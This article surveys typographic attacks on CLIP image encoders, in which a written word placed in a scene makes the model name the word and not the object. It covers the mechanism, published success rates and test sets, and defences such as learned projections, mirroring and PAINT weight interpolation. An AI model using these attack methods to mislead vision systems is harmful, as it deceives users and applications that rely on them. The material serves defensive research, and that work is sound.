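# Suppressing text reading inside CLIP vision encoders to resist typographic attacks

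## How CLIP learns to read, and how a written word can decide its answer

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, that OpenAI introduced in 2021. They are trained to give an image and a matching caption similar vectors, so a user can sort pictures into categories by typing the category names, with no further training. This training also teaches the image encoder to read. The technology news site The Decoder reported that CLIP classifies an apple as an iPod when the apple carries a handwritten note with the word "iPod". OpenAI called this a typographic attack, in which somebody places a misleading word in a scene or image and the model outputs the word instead of the object's name. Since 2022, several research groups have tried to remove or suppress reading inside the image encoder while preserving its ability to recognize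 objects. This work also matters for large vision-language models (LVLMs), which are language models that receive a vision encoder's output, because many of them use a CLIP encoder.

### Matching images to sentences

Alec Radford and colleagues described CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. For each pair the image encoder computes a vector *u* and the text encoder a vector *v* of the same length. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures how well they match:

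$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Training goes batch by batch. With *N* pairs in a batch, the model computes the similarity of every image with every caption, multiplies each similarity by a scale *s*, and turns the *N* results for image *i* into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p(j\mid i)=\frac{\exp\big(s\cos(u_i,v_j)\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp\big(s\cos(u_i,v_k)\big)}$$

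The loss for image *i* is −log *p*(*i* | *i*), which is large when the true caption gets a low probability. The same loss is calculated from each caption to the *N* images, and training minimises both together, which moves true pairs closer and false pairs apart. The encoder can lower the loss by using anything visible in an image that helps to pick its caption out of the batch, whether that is the shape of a fruit or a line of print.

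Zero-shot classification reuses the formula. The user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of an apple", and the softmax runs over these sentences instead of over the captions of a batch. The class with the highest probability is the answer. In the released models *s* is about 100, which makes small differences decisive. Suppose that the apple with the note has a similarity of 0.25 to the "apple" sentence and 0.29 to the "iPod" sentence. Scaled up, these become 25 and 29, and

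$$p(\text{iPod})=\frac{e^{29}}{e^{25}+e^{29}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4}}\approx 0.98$$

In this example, the image vector still matches "apple" quite well, but "iPod" scores 0.04 higher, which is enough to give it about 98% of the probability.

### Captions that repeat the print in the picture

Many images on the web contain print, and their captions often repeat it. The caption of a book cover, for example, usually contains the title, so the encoder can lower the loss by recognising the letters, even if it extracts nothing else from the cover. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) suggested that CLIP also confuses written words with the things they name because text on products, signs and labels tends to appear next to those things.

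Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how common the repetition is in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-caption pairs. They ran a text-recognition program over the images and compared its output with the captions. Text appeared in 54.6% of the images, and for about 61% of those the caption repeated at least one visible word exactly. (The paper's introduction puts this share above 90%, which its own counts do not bear out.)

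The same group then erased the text, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels, and used OpenAI's CLIP to score the altered images against their captions. The average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. As a control, they erased areas with the shapes and positions of text in other images, and the average fell only to 0.326. Most of the loss therefore came from removing the words themselves. When similarities are multiplied by 100, the gap of 0.029 between the two treatments changes the odds of a match by a factor of about 17. Some images scored higher without their text.

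The most direct evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who trained new CLIP models on different subsets of LAION-2B. Models trained mainly on captions that repeat the text in the image learned to read well but lost most of their zero-shot ability on other tasks. The evidence is less direct for OpenAI's own CLIP, which was trained on a different collection. But that model helped shape LAION-2B, whose builders used it to discard image-caption pairs scoring below 0.28. A model that reads gives high scores to pairs whose caption matches the text in the image, so the filter favored those pairs and passed the bias on to the next generation of encoders.

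### From the letters to the final vector

Most of the defences work on CLIP models whose image encoder is a vision transformer. This network cuts the image into a grid of square patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image gives 49 patches if each is 32 pixels wide, and 196 if each is 16. The network turns each patch into a vector, called a patch token, and adds one more vector, the class token, which summarises the whole image and belongs to no particular region.

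All tokens then pass through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights over all the tokens and copies in a weighted mixture of their information. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The heads and feed-forward networks add their outputs to a running sum for each token, called the residual stream. After the last layer, a linear map turns the class token into the image vector *u*.

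At the start, only the patches that cover the note contain information about the letters. The word can change *u* only if attention heads carry that information to the class token, either directly or through other tokens. Each component's output is one term in a sum, so a researcher can set that term to zero or another fixed value and observe what changes. This is called ablation, and one 2025 defence ablates the heads that carry information about text.

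### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, gave the first detailed account of how CLIP processes words in images. They studied versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet, an older design built from convolution filters, and worked mainly with the mid-sized RN50x4. For individual neurons near the end of the network, they collected the photographs that activated each one most strongly, synthesised images that would also activate it, and tested which English words activated it when drawn as pictures.

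One neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man and of spiders, to comic drawings of them, and to the written word "spider". Another responded to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. If a word and an object activate the same neuron, later stages cannot distinguish them from that neuron alone. Other neurons responded to plain spelling, such as the ending "-ing". The researchers found no word in a non-Latin script that the model connected with its meaning, although it could recognise many such scripts.

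These findings suggested an attack, which Goh and colleagues first tried by putting wrong handwritten labels on household items. To measure its success rate, they then used a program to print a chosen text at eight fixed positions on each of 1,000 validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes. They counted an attack as successful if the target class became the model's most likely class, and excluded images the model had already assigned to that class. Without added text, the model classified 74.2% of the images correctly.

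The word "trash" made the model classify 95.4% of the images as "waste container" while changing 7.6% of the pixels. "Shark" produced "great white shark" in 62.2% of cases, "meow" produced "Siamese cat" in 46.5%, and three dollar signs produced "piggy bank" in 36.4%. The best attack had a 97% success rate. In one example, the model classified an image as a chihuahua with a probability of 17.5% before the attack and as a pizza with a probability of 83.7% afterwards.

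The test used eight copies of a word, which are much more conspicuous than one note on an apple, and the authors had searched for texts that work well, so the published rates are a poor guide to how an average word would perform. The rates also come from a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features, not from zero-shot classification. According to the article's credits, Chelsea Voss, one of the authors, confirmed the effect with both methods.

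Materzyńska and colleagues tested, without using the text encoder, whether CLIP's image encoder places a photograph near a picture of its class name in black letters. The nearest class name was the right one for 10.6% of photographs on ImageNet and 15.6% on Places 365, a collection of scenes. Both figures are far above chance, which is below 1%, but well below ordinary zero-shot accuracy (56.7% and 37.3% with the same encoder and a plain label sentence). So the vectors for a thing and for its written name overlap only partly. Given a picture of a meaningless string of random letters, CLIP also picked the right string out of 20,000 in 61.8% of cases, compared with 76.4% for real words. Reading letters is thus at least partly separate from knowing what a word refers to, which gave the researchers reason to hope that they could remove the first ability and keep the second.

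Researchers disagree about how far the image encoder is at fault. In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue that the encoder extracts both the object and the word, and that the short list of labels forces the error. When they gave CLIP fuller descriptions to choose from, such as "an image of a cat with the word 'dog' written on it", it could pick the correct one for an attacked image. This supports the view that information about the object survives in the image vector, which every defence that edits the encoder depends on. Using fuller descriptions as a defence is inconvenient, because whoever writes them has to anticipate the word an attacker will choose.

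### Four ways to keep score

The literature uses several measures to judge a defence. Object accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model still classifies as the object shown. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the model assigns to the written word's class. Clean accuracy is zero-shot accuracy on images with no attack text added, and it shows whether a defence has damaged recognition in general.

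Optical character recognition (OCR) accuracy is the share of word images for which the model picks the written word. A common test is IIIT5K, a set of photographed words cropped from their surroundings. On this set, Materzyńska and colleagues found that unedited CLIP chose the right word from 1,000 candidates in 69.4% of cases. A defence that suppresses reading should lower this number, which matters little for sorting photographs of animals but a great deal for reading street signs.

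When a model can choose only between the object and the written word, object accuracy and attack success add up to 100%, so a ten-point gain in one is a ten-point fall in the other. With more labels, the model can also answer with something else, and the two measures can change by different amounts. In an invented example, a model at first answers with the object for 40% of the images, the word for 50% and something else for 10%. After a defence, the shares are 45%, 20% and 35%. Attack success has fallen by 30 points, but object accuracy has risen by only 5, because most of the images no longer labelled with the word now get another wrong label.

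The number of labels also sets the accuracy expected from random guessing. With two labels, guessing gives an object accuracy of 50%, and a lower figure means that the prediction matches the written word more often than the object. With a hundred labels, guessing gives 1%. Two papers can therefore report quite different figures for the same encoder and photographs because their label lists differ.

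### The test sets

Research on typographic attacks often uses four collections of real photographs. The sizes below come from the comparison in *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the largest of the four.

| Test set | Images | Different objects | Different attack words |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAINT | 110 | 89 | 87 |
| Disentangling | 180 | 20 | 8 |
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
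| SCAM | 1,162 | 660 | 206 |

The first three sets were released with defences, PAINT and Disentangling in 2022 and RTA-100 in 2023. Materzyńska and colleagues collected Disentangling. They report 180 images in their text and 200 in one caption, while some later papers count 171. Unedited CLIP had an object accuracy of 49.4% on this set. Measurements on the small sets are coarse because a single photograph in PAINT changes accuracy by almost one percentage point, and Disentangling uses only eight words.

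Researchers who need more images use a program to add the words. For ImageNet-100 with added words, they take photographs from 100 of ImageNet's classes and put the name of a wrong class on each one. This takes almost no effort and provides a matching clean image for every attacked one, but the attacked images are somewhat less realistic.

SCAM combines both approaches. Nine contributors photographed objects at home, in shops and in traffic, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word handwritten on it. Westerhoff and colleagues then made a clean version of each photo by painting over the note in its own colour, and a synthetic version by putting the same word back in a standard typeface. They tested 99 encoders on all three versions, with the object and the attack word as the only two labels. The handwritten words lowered object accuracy by 26 percentage points on average.

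### Which encoders give way

Accuracy varies widely around the average, and OpenAI's original models do worst. The following figures show object accuracy on SCAM for three sizes of vision transformer, first with the handwritten note and then with the printed word. The number in each encoder's name is the patch width in pixels.

| Encoder | OpenAI's data | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 60.8% / 33.6% | 74.7% / 56.2% |
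| ViT-B-16 | 39.7% / 20.2% | 69.2% / 52.3% |
| ViT-L-14 | 40.1% / 26.6% | 62.5% / 48.2% |

All six score above 96% on the clean versions, so the objects pose no difficulty. The advantage of LAION-2B is a little surprising, because Lin and colleagues found that the LAION-2B model had a stronger bias towards text than OpenAI's on pictures of isolated words. How well an encoder matches a word on a blank background evidently does not determine how much weight the word gets when the picture also contains an object.

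Among ViT-B-16 models from the OpenCLIP project, which trains open versions of CLIP, object accuracy under handwriting ranges from 68.4% to 91.8% depending on the training data. Part of this range may reflect the amount of training. The model names indicate about one billion training samples for the most resistant models and 34 billion for the LAION-2B model, and an encoder trained on fewer samples may read less well. Some of the smallest models in the study show this. The attack makes no difference to them, but they recognise only about 73% of the objects even with the note painted over.

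But the choice of data matters even when the amount of training is equal. Among the models trained on one billion samples, one whose images and captions were chosen for overlap with ImageNet's class names kept 91.8%, while one whose pairs were chosen by their OpenAI CLIP score kept 71.2%. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that filtering with a vulnerable CLIP appears to pass on the vulnerability, which agrees with Lin and colleagues' account of LAION-2B.

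Patch size is the second factor. Encoders with smaller patches are generally more susceptible. In the cleanest comparison, between two models that differ in little else, ViT-B-16 does worse than ViT-B-32 by 21 points with OpenAI's data and 5.5 points with LAION-2B. A plausible explanation is that smaller patches make small letters easier to resolve. One exception is the very large ViT-bigG-14, which has smaller patches than ViT-B-16 but keeps more of its accuracy with LAION-2B, at 70.9%. Across all 99 encoders, the number of parameters showed no clear relation to the loss of accuracy. Larger notes reduced accuracy more than smaller ones.

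Printed words lowered object accuracy by 36 points on average, ten more than handwriting. Westerhoff and colleagues nevertheless consider synthetic attacks a reliable proxy for real ones. Among encoders that scored over 90% on the clean pictures, the handwritten and printed words led to the same outcome on an average of about 85% of the images. Print succeeded on 95% of the images where handwriting succeeded, but handwriting succeeded on only 69% of the images where print did. Tests with printed words thus overstate how often a real note would fool an encoder. They can also reverse the ranking of two encoders with similar accuracy. OpenAI's ViT-B-16 does better than its high-resolution ViT-L-14 under handwriting (39.7% to 33.9%) but worse under print (20.2% to 26.4%).

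## 2022: Projections that separate written words from depicted objects

Materzyńska and colleagues looked for a defence that leaves the encoder unchanged. They multiplied CLIP's final image vector by a matrix trained to keep what the picture shows and drop what is written in it, a projection they called "forget to spell". They trained a second projection, "learn to spell", to keep the writing and drop the picture. Both can work fully only if writing and objects occupy different directions in CLIP's final vector.

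### Evidence for and against a separate place for reading

Materzyńska and colleagues' earlier tests gave conflicting evidence on whether CLIP mixes written words with depicted objects. CLIP partly matches objects with their printed names, but it can also read meaningless strings. The researchers found further evidence of mixing when they connected CLIP to VQGAN, a network that turns a numerical code into an image. A program adjusted the code until CLIP's vector for the image matched its vector for a text prompt. With the prompts "peas", "time", "focus" and "police", the images showed the subject but also contained letters of the word. The program keeps changes that raise the similarity, so spelling out a word evidently raises it.

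### The training examples and the loss

Each training example has five parts. The right-hand column gives an invented case.

| Symbol | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $x_i$ | A photograph | A teapot |
| $y_i$ | Its class label, as text | "an image of a teapot" |
| $x_t$ | A picture of a string on a white background | The letters "wing" |
| $y_t$ | The same string, as text | "wing" |
| $x_{it}$ | The photograph with the string added | The teapot with "wing" printed over it |

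The photographs and labels come from ImageNet. Half of the strings are English words from a list of about 200,000, and half are random letters, so the matrix has to handle spelling in general. The researchers set aside a tenth of the words for testing. They computed all the vectors beforehand with CLIP ViT-B/32, which produces 512 numbers per vector, and then trained only the matrix *W*, in a single pass through the data.

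For any two parts *a* and *b*, let *L*(*a*, *b*) be the matching loss with which CLIP itself was trained, computed on the vectors after multiplication by *W*. Three pairs should match if only the picture counts, and three should match if only the writing counts:

$$L_{\text{picture}}=L(x_i,y_i)+L(x_{it},y_i)+L(x_{it},x_i)$$

$$L_{\text{writing}}=L(x_t,y_t)+L(x_{it},y_t)+L(x_{it},x_t)$$

The two projections use these sums with opposite signs:

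$$L_{\text{forget}}=L_{\text{picture}}-L_{\text{writing}}+\gamma\,\|I-WW^{\top}\|$$

$$L_{\text{spell}}=L_{\text{writing}}-L_{\text{picture}}+\gamma\,\|I-WW^{\top}\|$$

Training minimises each total, which for "forget to spell" means minimising the picture losses and maximising the writing losses. This moves the image of the teapot with "wing" written on it towards the clean teapot image and away from the word. Training for "learn to spell" does the reverse.

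The final versions omit some loss terms because the researchers got better results without them. "Forget to spell" keeps all three picture losses but only one writing loss. "Learn to spell" keeps all three writing losses and one picture loss, the one that compares a photograph with and without the string. The picture losses account for most of the forgetting. Using them alone reduced CLIP's accuracy at matching pictures of real words to text from 76.3% to 8.5%. Adding the writing loss reduced it to 1.4% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

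### Perpendicular rows and the number of dimensions

The last term, with γ set to 0.5, is the orthogonality constraint. *W* has one row for each number in its output, and *WW*ᵀ equals the identity matrix *I* when every row has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. Multiplying a vector by such a matrix keeps the vector's components along the directions of the rows and discards the rest. It doesn't stretch any of these directions relative to the others, so it preserves lengths and angles within the part it keeps.

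Removing the constraint lowered the clean accuracy of "forget to spell" on ImageNet from 50.4% to 12.9%. The drop was smaller for "learn to spell", whose accuracy on pictures of real words fell from 91.9% to 82.1%.

It also explains why the output has to be shorter than the input. A matrix with 512 perpendicular rows only rotates the space and leaves every cosine unchanged, so it removes no information. For "learn to spell", the researchers tried every multiple of 32 up to 512 and measured how well each projection matched pictures of random letters to text. Accuracy peaked at 64 dimensions, so they inferred that 64 dimensions can encode the ability to recognise writing. The other 448 may still contain traces of it.

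The "forget to spell" projection uses 256 dimensions, which worked best for matching a photograph with added text to its clean version. Keeping fewer dimensions can remove a concept more thoroughly, but it also leaves less room for other information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which tested a different kind of projection on other data, found that a removed concept became steadily harder to recover as the projection kept fewer dimensions.

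### A small example

Suppose that image vectors had only three numbers. The first measures how much the picture looks like an apple, the second how much it looks like an iPod, and the third how strongly the written word "iPod" appears. An apple with a note might have the vector *u* = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The "apple" sentence has the vector *a* = (1, 0, 0). The "iPod" sentence has *p* = (0, 0.6, 0.8), because in training it accompanied both pictures of the device and its printed name. The cosines are

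$$\cos(u,a)=0.60,\qquad \cos(u,p)=0.64$$

and the word wins. Now apply a projection that drops the third number:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad Wu=(0.6,\,0),\quad Wa=(1,\,0),\quad Wp=(0,\,0.6)$$

The projection removes the written word and keeps the object, so the cosine with "apple" rises to 1 and the cosine with "iPod" falls to 0.

This works because the word's direction, (0, 0, 1), is perpendicular to both object directions. Suppose instead that the written word pushes the vector along (0, 0.8, 0.6), which is close to the direction of a real iPod. The neuron that Goh and colleagues found to respond both to spiders and to the word "spider" suggests that CLIP contains overlaps of this kind. The apple with the note now has the vector

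$$0.6\,(1,0,0)+0.8\,(0,0.8,0.6)=(0.6,\,0.64,\,0.48)$$

After the same projection, (0.6, 0.64) remains. Its cosine is 0.68 with "apple" and 0.73 with "iPod", so the attack still succeeds.

The alternative is to remove the word's whole direction. *SANER* (2024), a paper on social bias in CLIP, gives the general formula, in which the columns of *U* are the directions to remove:

$$P=I-U(U^{\top}U)^{-1}U^{\top}$$

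With the tilted word direction, *P* turns the apple's vector into (0.6, 0, 0) and defeats the attack, but it also shortens the vector of a real iPod, (0, 1, 0), to a length of 0.6. A red iPod that looks a little like an apple might have the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the "iPod" sentence mixes device and word in the same proportions as before, this picture has a cosine of 0.75 with "iPod" and 0.60 with "apple" before the projection. Afterward, the cosines are 0.62 with "iPod" and 0.78 with "apple", so CLIP mislabels a clean photograph of an iPod as an apple.

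When the directions for words and objects overlap, a projection has to keep some of the word or remove some of the object. The orthogonality constraint does not help. It makes the rows of *W* perpendicular to each other, but the encoder has already determined the angle between objects and words.

### Results on labels, words and generated images

The following table shows accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs and on the real words held out for testing. In the reading rows, the model had to pick the right word out of 20,258.

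| Task | CLIP | Forget to spell | Learn to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph to its label | 56.7% | 50.4% | 0.2% |
| Photograph with added word to its label | 33.0% | 40.6% | 0.1% |
| Picture of a word to the word as text | 76.3% | 1.4% | 91.9% |
| Photograph with added word to the word as text | 62.6% | 0.2% | 90.3% |
| Photograph with added word to a picture of the word | 98.9% | 9.1% | 99.5% |

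"Forget to spell" gained 7.6 points of accuracy on photographs with an added word and lost 6.3 on clean ones. An added word still lowered its accuracy by almost ten points, compared with 24 for unedited CLIP. The projected vectors also kept a good deal of information about the word. In the last row, they found the right picture in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.005% for random guessing. The abstract's claim that the method can "cleanly separate" the two abilities is therefore too strong.

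Results were much better on real photographs, with object accuracy on the Disentangling set rising from 49.4% to 77.2%. The matrix's training data contained only text added by a program, with no handwritten labels on real objects.

*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) tested the published matrix on more data. It used the same encoder and applied the matrix to both image and text vectors.

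| Test | CLIP | Forget to spell |
|---|---|---|
| Disentangling, real labels | 43.3% | 77.8% |
| PAINT, real labels | 50.0% | 55.5% |
| RTA-100, real labels | 47.2% | 57.6% |
| Ten datasets with printed words, average | 34.6% | 37.4% |
| The same ten datasets, clean, average | 61.6% | 49.5% |

The large gain on Disentangling did not carry over to the other sets. On PAINT, the gain was only six photographs out of 110. Disentangling uses only eight attack words, so a few favourable ones can change its result a lot. Average clean accuracy fell by 12 points, about twice the loss that Materzyńska and colleagues had measured on ImageNet alone.

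The losses also vary by dataset. *CLIP in Mirror* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that clean accuracy fell from 84.1% to 55.0% on photographs of food and from 58.7% to 40.3% on car models. Even when the pictures contained misleading words, CLIP was more accurate on food without the defence (57.2%) than with it (43.4%), and the same was true of cars and aircraft.

A plausible explanation is that the matrix was trained to keep directions that distinguish ImageNet's classes, and the directions that distinguish one car model or dish from another may lie outside the 256 it kept. Some loss of accuracy on ImageNet itself was also to be expected. *DEFTS* (2026) points out that a zero-shot prediction depends only on the part of the image vector that lies in the space spanned by the class sentences. The sentences for ImageNet's thousand classes span the whole space, so a projection to half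 the dimensions must discard some directions that the classifier uses.

"Learn to spell" did better on unfamiliar material. On the photographed words of IIIT5K, the 128-dimension version picked the right word from 1,000 candidates 67.7% of the time, against 69.4% for CLIP's full vector. With all 1,772 distinct words in the dataset as candidates, it scored 63.2% and CLIP scored 63.0%. With 64 dimensions the scores were 64.6% and 61.2%, and without the orthogonality constraint they fell to 44.8% and 39.0%. A quarter or even an eighth of the dimensions therefore kept most of CLIP's reading ability. Materzyńska and colleagues report this test only for "learn to spell", so there is no figure for how well "forget to spell" reads photographed words.

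In the last experiment, the researchers repeated the image generation with each projection. They used 1,000 real words and 1,000 random strings as prompts and ran a text-recognition program on the images. They counted a detected word if it covered more than a tenth of the image and shared at least two letters with the prompt. The "learn to spell" projection produced detectable text about 25 percentage points more often than unedited CLIP and 55 points more often than "forget to spell". The difference was larger for real words than for random strings.

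Images made with "forget to spell" still contained texture that resembled writing, though it looked more like Asian scripts than the Latin alphabet. The count requires letters from the prompt, so it misses this texture and overstates how completely writing disappeared. Without the orthogonality constraint, "forget to spell" produced the same red pattern for every prompt.

### Limits of editing only the final vector

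Because the matrix acts after the encoder has finished, it cannot recover any information about the object that a written word displaced in an earlier layer. The method also doesn't show where text reading happens in the network, which researchers investigated in 2025 by probing each layer. It protects only systems that use the projected vector, not those that take their input from an earlier point in the encoder.

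Azuma and Matsui object that users must update any image vectors they have stored, and that the method does not transfer directly to RegionCLIP, an object detector whose image encoder comes from CLIP. Updating the vectors is a minor problem here, since users can multiply them by *W* without processing the images again. Transfer is a more serious problem, because further training has changed RegionCLIP's encoder and the old matrix may no longer fit. A new matrix requires labelled photographs, although a program can supply the words and the altered images.

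A fixed projection also removes writing where it is useful. With the "forget to spell" projection, a classifier loses the title of a book along with the misleading note on an apple. *SANER* describes the same problem with gender, where projecting gender out of CLIP's text vectors also removes it from "A photo of a female doctor", even though the user has asked for it. This loss does not matter for some purposes, and *ASAP* (2024) used the projection to remove text from CLIP vectors before looking for visual patterns in AI-generated images.

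### Whether a linear projection can remove the word

The reading tests for "forget to spell" check whether the nearest vector is the right one. A low score means that the word no longer matches its own text vector, which is what matters for zero-shot classification, but information about the word may remain. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) examined other methods of removing concepts and found that even when a linear classifier could hardly detect the concept in the edited vectors, a small neural network sometimes could, and so could linear classifiers fitted separately to each class. Materzyńska and colleagues tried neither test on CLIP, so a network that receives the projected vector as input might still learn to read from it.

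Some later papers assume partial separation. In *Zero-Shot Visual Concept Blending Without Text Guidance*, Makino, Yamaguchi and Sakai (2025) cite the 2022 result as one reason for treating projected CLIP vectors as "partially disentangled", and build an image-editing method on this assumption without testing it separately.

Wang and colleagues tested how far the final vector can be split, using mirrored images. A mirrored dog still looks like a dog, but most mirrored words become unreadable. They therefore compared CLIP's vectors for an image and its mirror image, and treated every number whose sign changed as belonging to the text. About 7% of the numbers changed sign on clean images, compared with 24% on images with added words.

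Setting the "text" numbers to zero removed only part of the word's influence, whereas it would have removed all of it if writing and objects used different numbers. Average object accuracy on 13 attacked datasets rose from 37.6% to 46.0%, and the share of words the model recognised on the three real-world sets fell from 36.4% to 23.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that any number in the vector may carry both kinds of information, and attribute the incomplete separation to "deep entanglement". Their result does not rule out a better linear projection, because a matrix like *W* can use directions that combine many numbers, while their test could only keep or delete each number individually.

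Their full method adds the mirrored image's vector to the numbers that kept their sign, which raised object accuracy to 54.4% and lowered word recognition to 5.3%. It outperformed "forget to spell" on PAINT (67.3% to 55.5%) and RTA-100 (64.9% to 57.6%) but not on Disentangling (73.9% to 77.8%). (The paper's table gives its own PAINT and Disentangling figures the other way round, but only this order corresponds to whole numbers of photographs.)

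The mirrored image alone did even better, with 56.0% object accuracy and 0.6% word recognition. Making the word unreadable before it entered the encoder lowered clean accuracy only from 61.6% to 61.4%, whereas removing the word from the final vector had lowered it by 12 points. Most of that 12-point loss was therefore not necessary to ignore text. However, an attacker can easily defeat mirroring alone by writing the word backwards. When Wang and colleagues mirrored all the test images in advance, object accuracy fell back to 37.6%.

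## 2022: Patching the encoder by averaging old and fine-tuned weights

*Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) introduced PAINT, short for "patching with interpolation", as a general method for improving CLIP on tasks where it does badly. Typographic attacks were one of its applications. PAINT retrains the encoder, so it can in principle change how any layer handles letters, whereas a projection can only edit the encoder's output vector.

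### One mixing coefficient

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of a task it fails at, can repair the failure but usually makes the model worse at other tasks. To limit this loss, PAINT fine-tunes the model and then moves its weights part of the way back to their original values by averaging the two sets.

In the first step, the image encoder trains on the new task while the text encoder stays fixed. Every class sentence therefore keeps its old vector, and users can still type in any class names they like. The second step averages the original weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁, one by one:

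$$\theta_{\text{patch}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

The mixing coefficient α lies between 0 and 1. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.28, for example, its value at α = 0.25 is 0.22. Averaging the weights produces a single encoder of the original size, which takes no longer to run. Averaging the outputs of the two models would require running both.

The researchers choose α using held-out images from the patching task, which the model should learn, and from supported tasks, which it already does well and should keep doing well. A good α raises accuracy on the patching task a lot and hardly lowers it on the supported tasks. Trying many values takes little compute because none of them needs further training.

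The project's interactive demonstration uses MNIST (handwritten digits) as the patching task and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles) as the supported task. With CLIP ViT-B/32 and α at about 0.25, MNIST accuracy rises by around 50 points and CIFAR-10 accuracy hardly drops. Across nine tasks on which CLIP did poorly, PAINT raised accuracy by 15 to 60 points and kept ImageNet accuracy within one point of the original. It worked better on larger models, and one model could be patched for several tasks.

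PAINT can make CLIP either better at recognising written characters or less likely to answer with them, depending on the training images and their labels. Patching on MNIST, for example, trains CLIP to read handwritten digits.

### Why a straight line can keep both abilities

It isn't obvious that averaging the weights of two networks should give a working network. One explanation is that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. Let *m* be the lead of the correct label in similarity over its strongest rival, so that the model is right when *m* is positive. For small changes in the weights, *m* moves roughly in proportion to α:

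$$m(\alpha)\approx(1-\alpha)\,m_0+\alpha\,m_1$$

The apple with the "iPod" note has similarities of 0.25 for "apple" and 0.29 for "iPod", so the lead of "apple" is −0.04. If fine-tuning on attacked images raises this lead to +0.12, the averaged model gets the apple right once α exceeds 0.25. If fine-tuning also lowers the lead of "car" on an ordinary car photograph from +0.06 to −0.02, the averaged model still gets the car right as long as α is below 0.75. Any α between 0.25 and 0.75 then gives the right answer for both images, although the original and fine-tuned models each get one wrong.

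This depends on how large the correct answer's lead was before fine-tuning. If the car's lead had started at only +0.01 and fallen to −0.07, the model would start getting the car wrong at α = 0.125, before it got the apple right, and no α would get both right. PAINT should therefore do the most harm on supported tasks where CLIP's correct answers have small leads, such as telling similar classes apart.

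The approximation can also fail when the two sets of weights are far apart. For example, a network that multiplies its input by *w* and then by *v* returns the input unchanged when both weights are 1, and also when both are −1, because the minus signs cancel. Averaging these two solutions sets both weights to 0, so the network returns 0 for every input. Fine-tuning makes such a failure less likely because it starts from the original weights and usually takes small steps away from them.

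Work on mode connectivity, which is whether low-error paths join different trained networks, is relevant to what the patch may have changed. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) compared networks that rely on different mechanisms, defined by which input changes leave the output unaffected. They found that two models use dissimilar mechanisms when no straight low-error path joins them. Models joined by such a path may still use different mechanisms, so a successful average does not prove that PAINT left CLIP's way of reading intact. The paper also showed that plain fine-tuning can leave a model relying on a misleading cue. The experiments used synthetic datasets, not CLIP, but this second result is a reason not to assume that a patched encoder has stopped reading just because it scores better.

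### From printed scene names to handwritten notes

For the typographic experiment, Ilharco and colleagues used a program to draw wrong class names on photographs from SUN397, a dataset covering 397 kinds of scenes. Each image kept its correct scene label, so fine-tuning trained the encoder to match the picture despite the word. They tested the patched model on attacked SUN397 images and on 110 photographs of real objects with misleading labels, where the model had to choose between the object and the word.

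The real photographs are a demanding test of the patch because they show individual objects with handwritten words, while the model trained on scenes with printed words. Patching still reduced the effect of the attacks.

Azuma and Matsui give the most detailed figures. They repeated the method with different patching data, fine-tuning the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet-100 photographs with wrong class names printed on them, and set α to 0.35. Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization*, later reprinted results for several more of the individual datasets. Each table cell gives accuracy before and after patching.

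| Dataset | Clean images | With a printed wrong word |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.0% → 61.8% | 39.1% → 55.9% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 61.7% → 61.7% | 34.0% → 53.6% |
| Everyday objects (Caltech101) | 88.6% → 88.5% | 64.0% → 83.6% |
| Pet breeds | 87.4% → 85.2% | 59.0% → 76.5% |
| Flower species | 66.3% → 64.7% | 31.3% → 54.9% |
| Textures | 44.6% → 42.6% | 25.5% → 36.6% |
| Car models | 58.7% → 55.3% | 21.0% → 33.4% |
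| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 43.0% → 38.2% | 4.9% → 17.3% |
| Average of all ten datasets | 61.6% → 59.6% | 34.6% → 49.9% |

Printed words lowered the model's accuracy by 27 points on average before patching and by just under 10 afterwards. Patching reduced clean accuracy by about two points, while the "forget to spell" projection reduced it by 12 on the same datasets.

The loss is uneven, however. The patched model's results hardly changed on ImageNet and SUN397 but fell by 3.4 points on car models and 4.8 on satellite images. Anyone who chose α by checking only ImageNet would have missed these drops. Choosing α this way protects only the supported tasks that are checked, and those closest to the patching data are likely to lose the least.

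Gains were smaller with real labels. Object accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.2% on the 110 PAINT photographs (nine more correct), from 43.3% to 53.2% on Disentangling and from 47.2% to 53.6% on RTA-100. Azuma and Matsui had the model choose among all the object and label names in each set, rather than between two names, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the original experiment.

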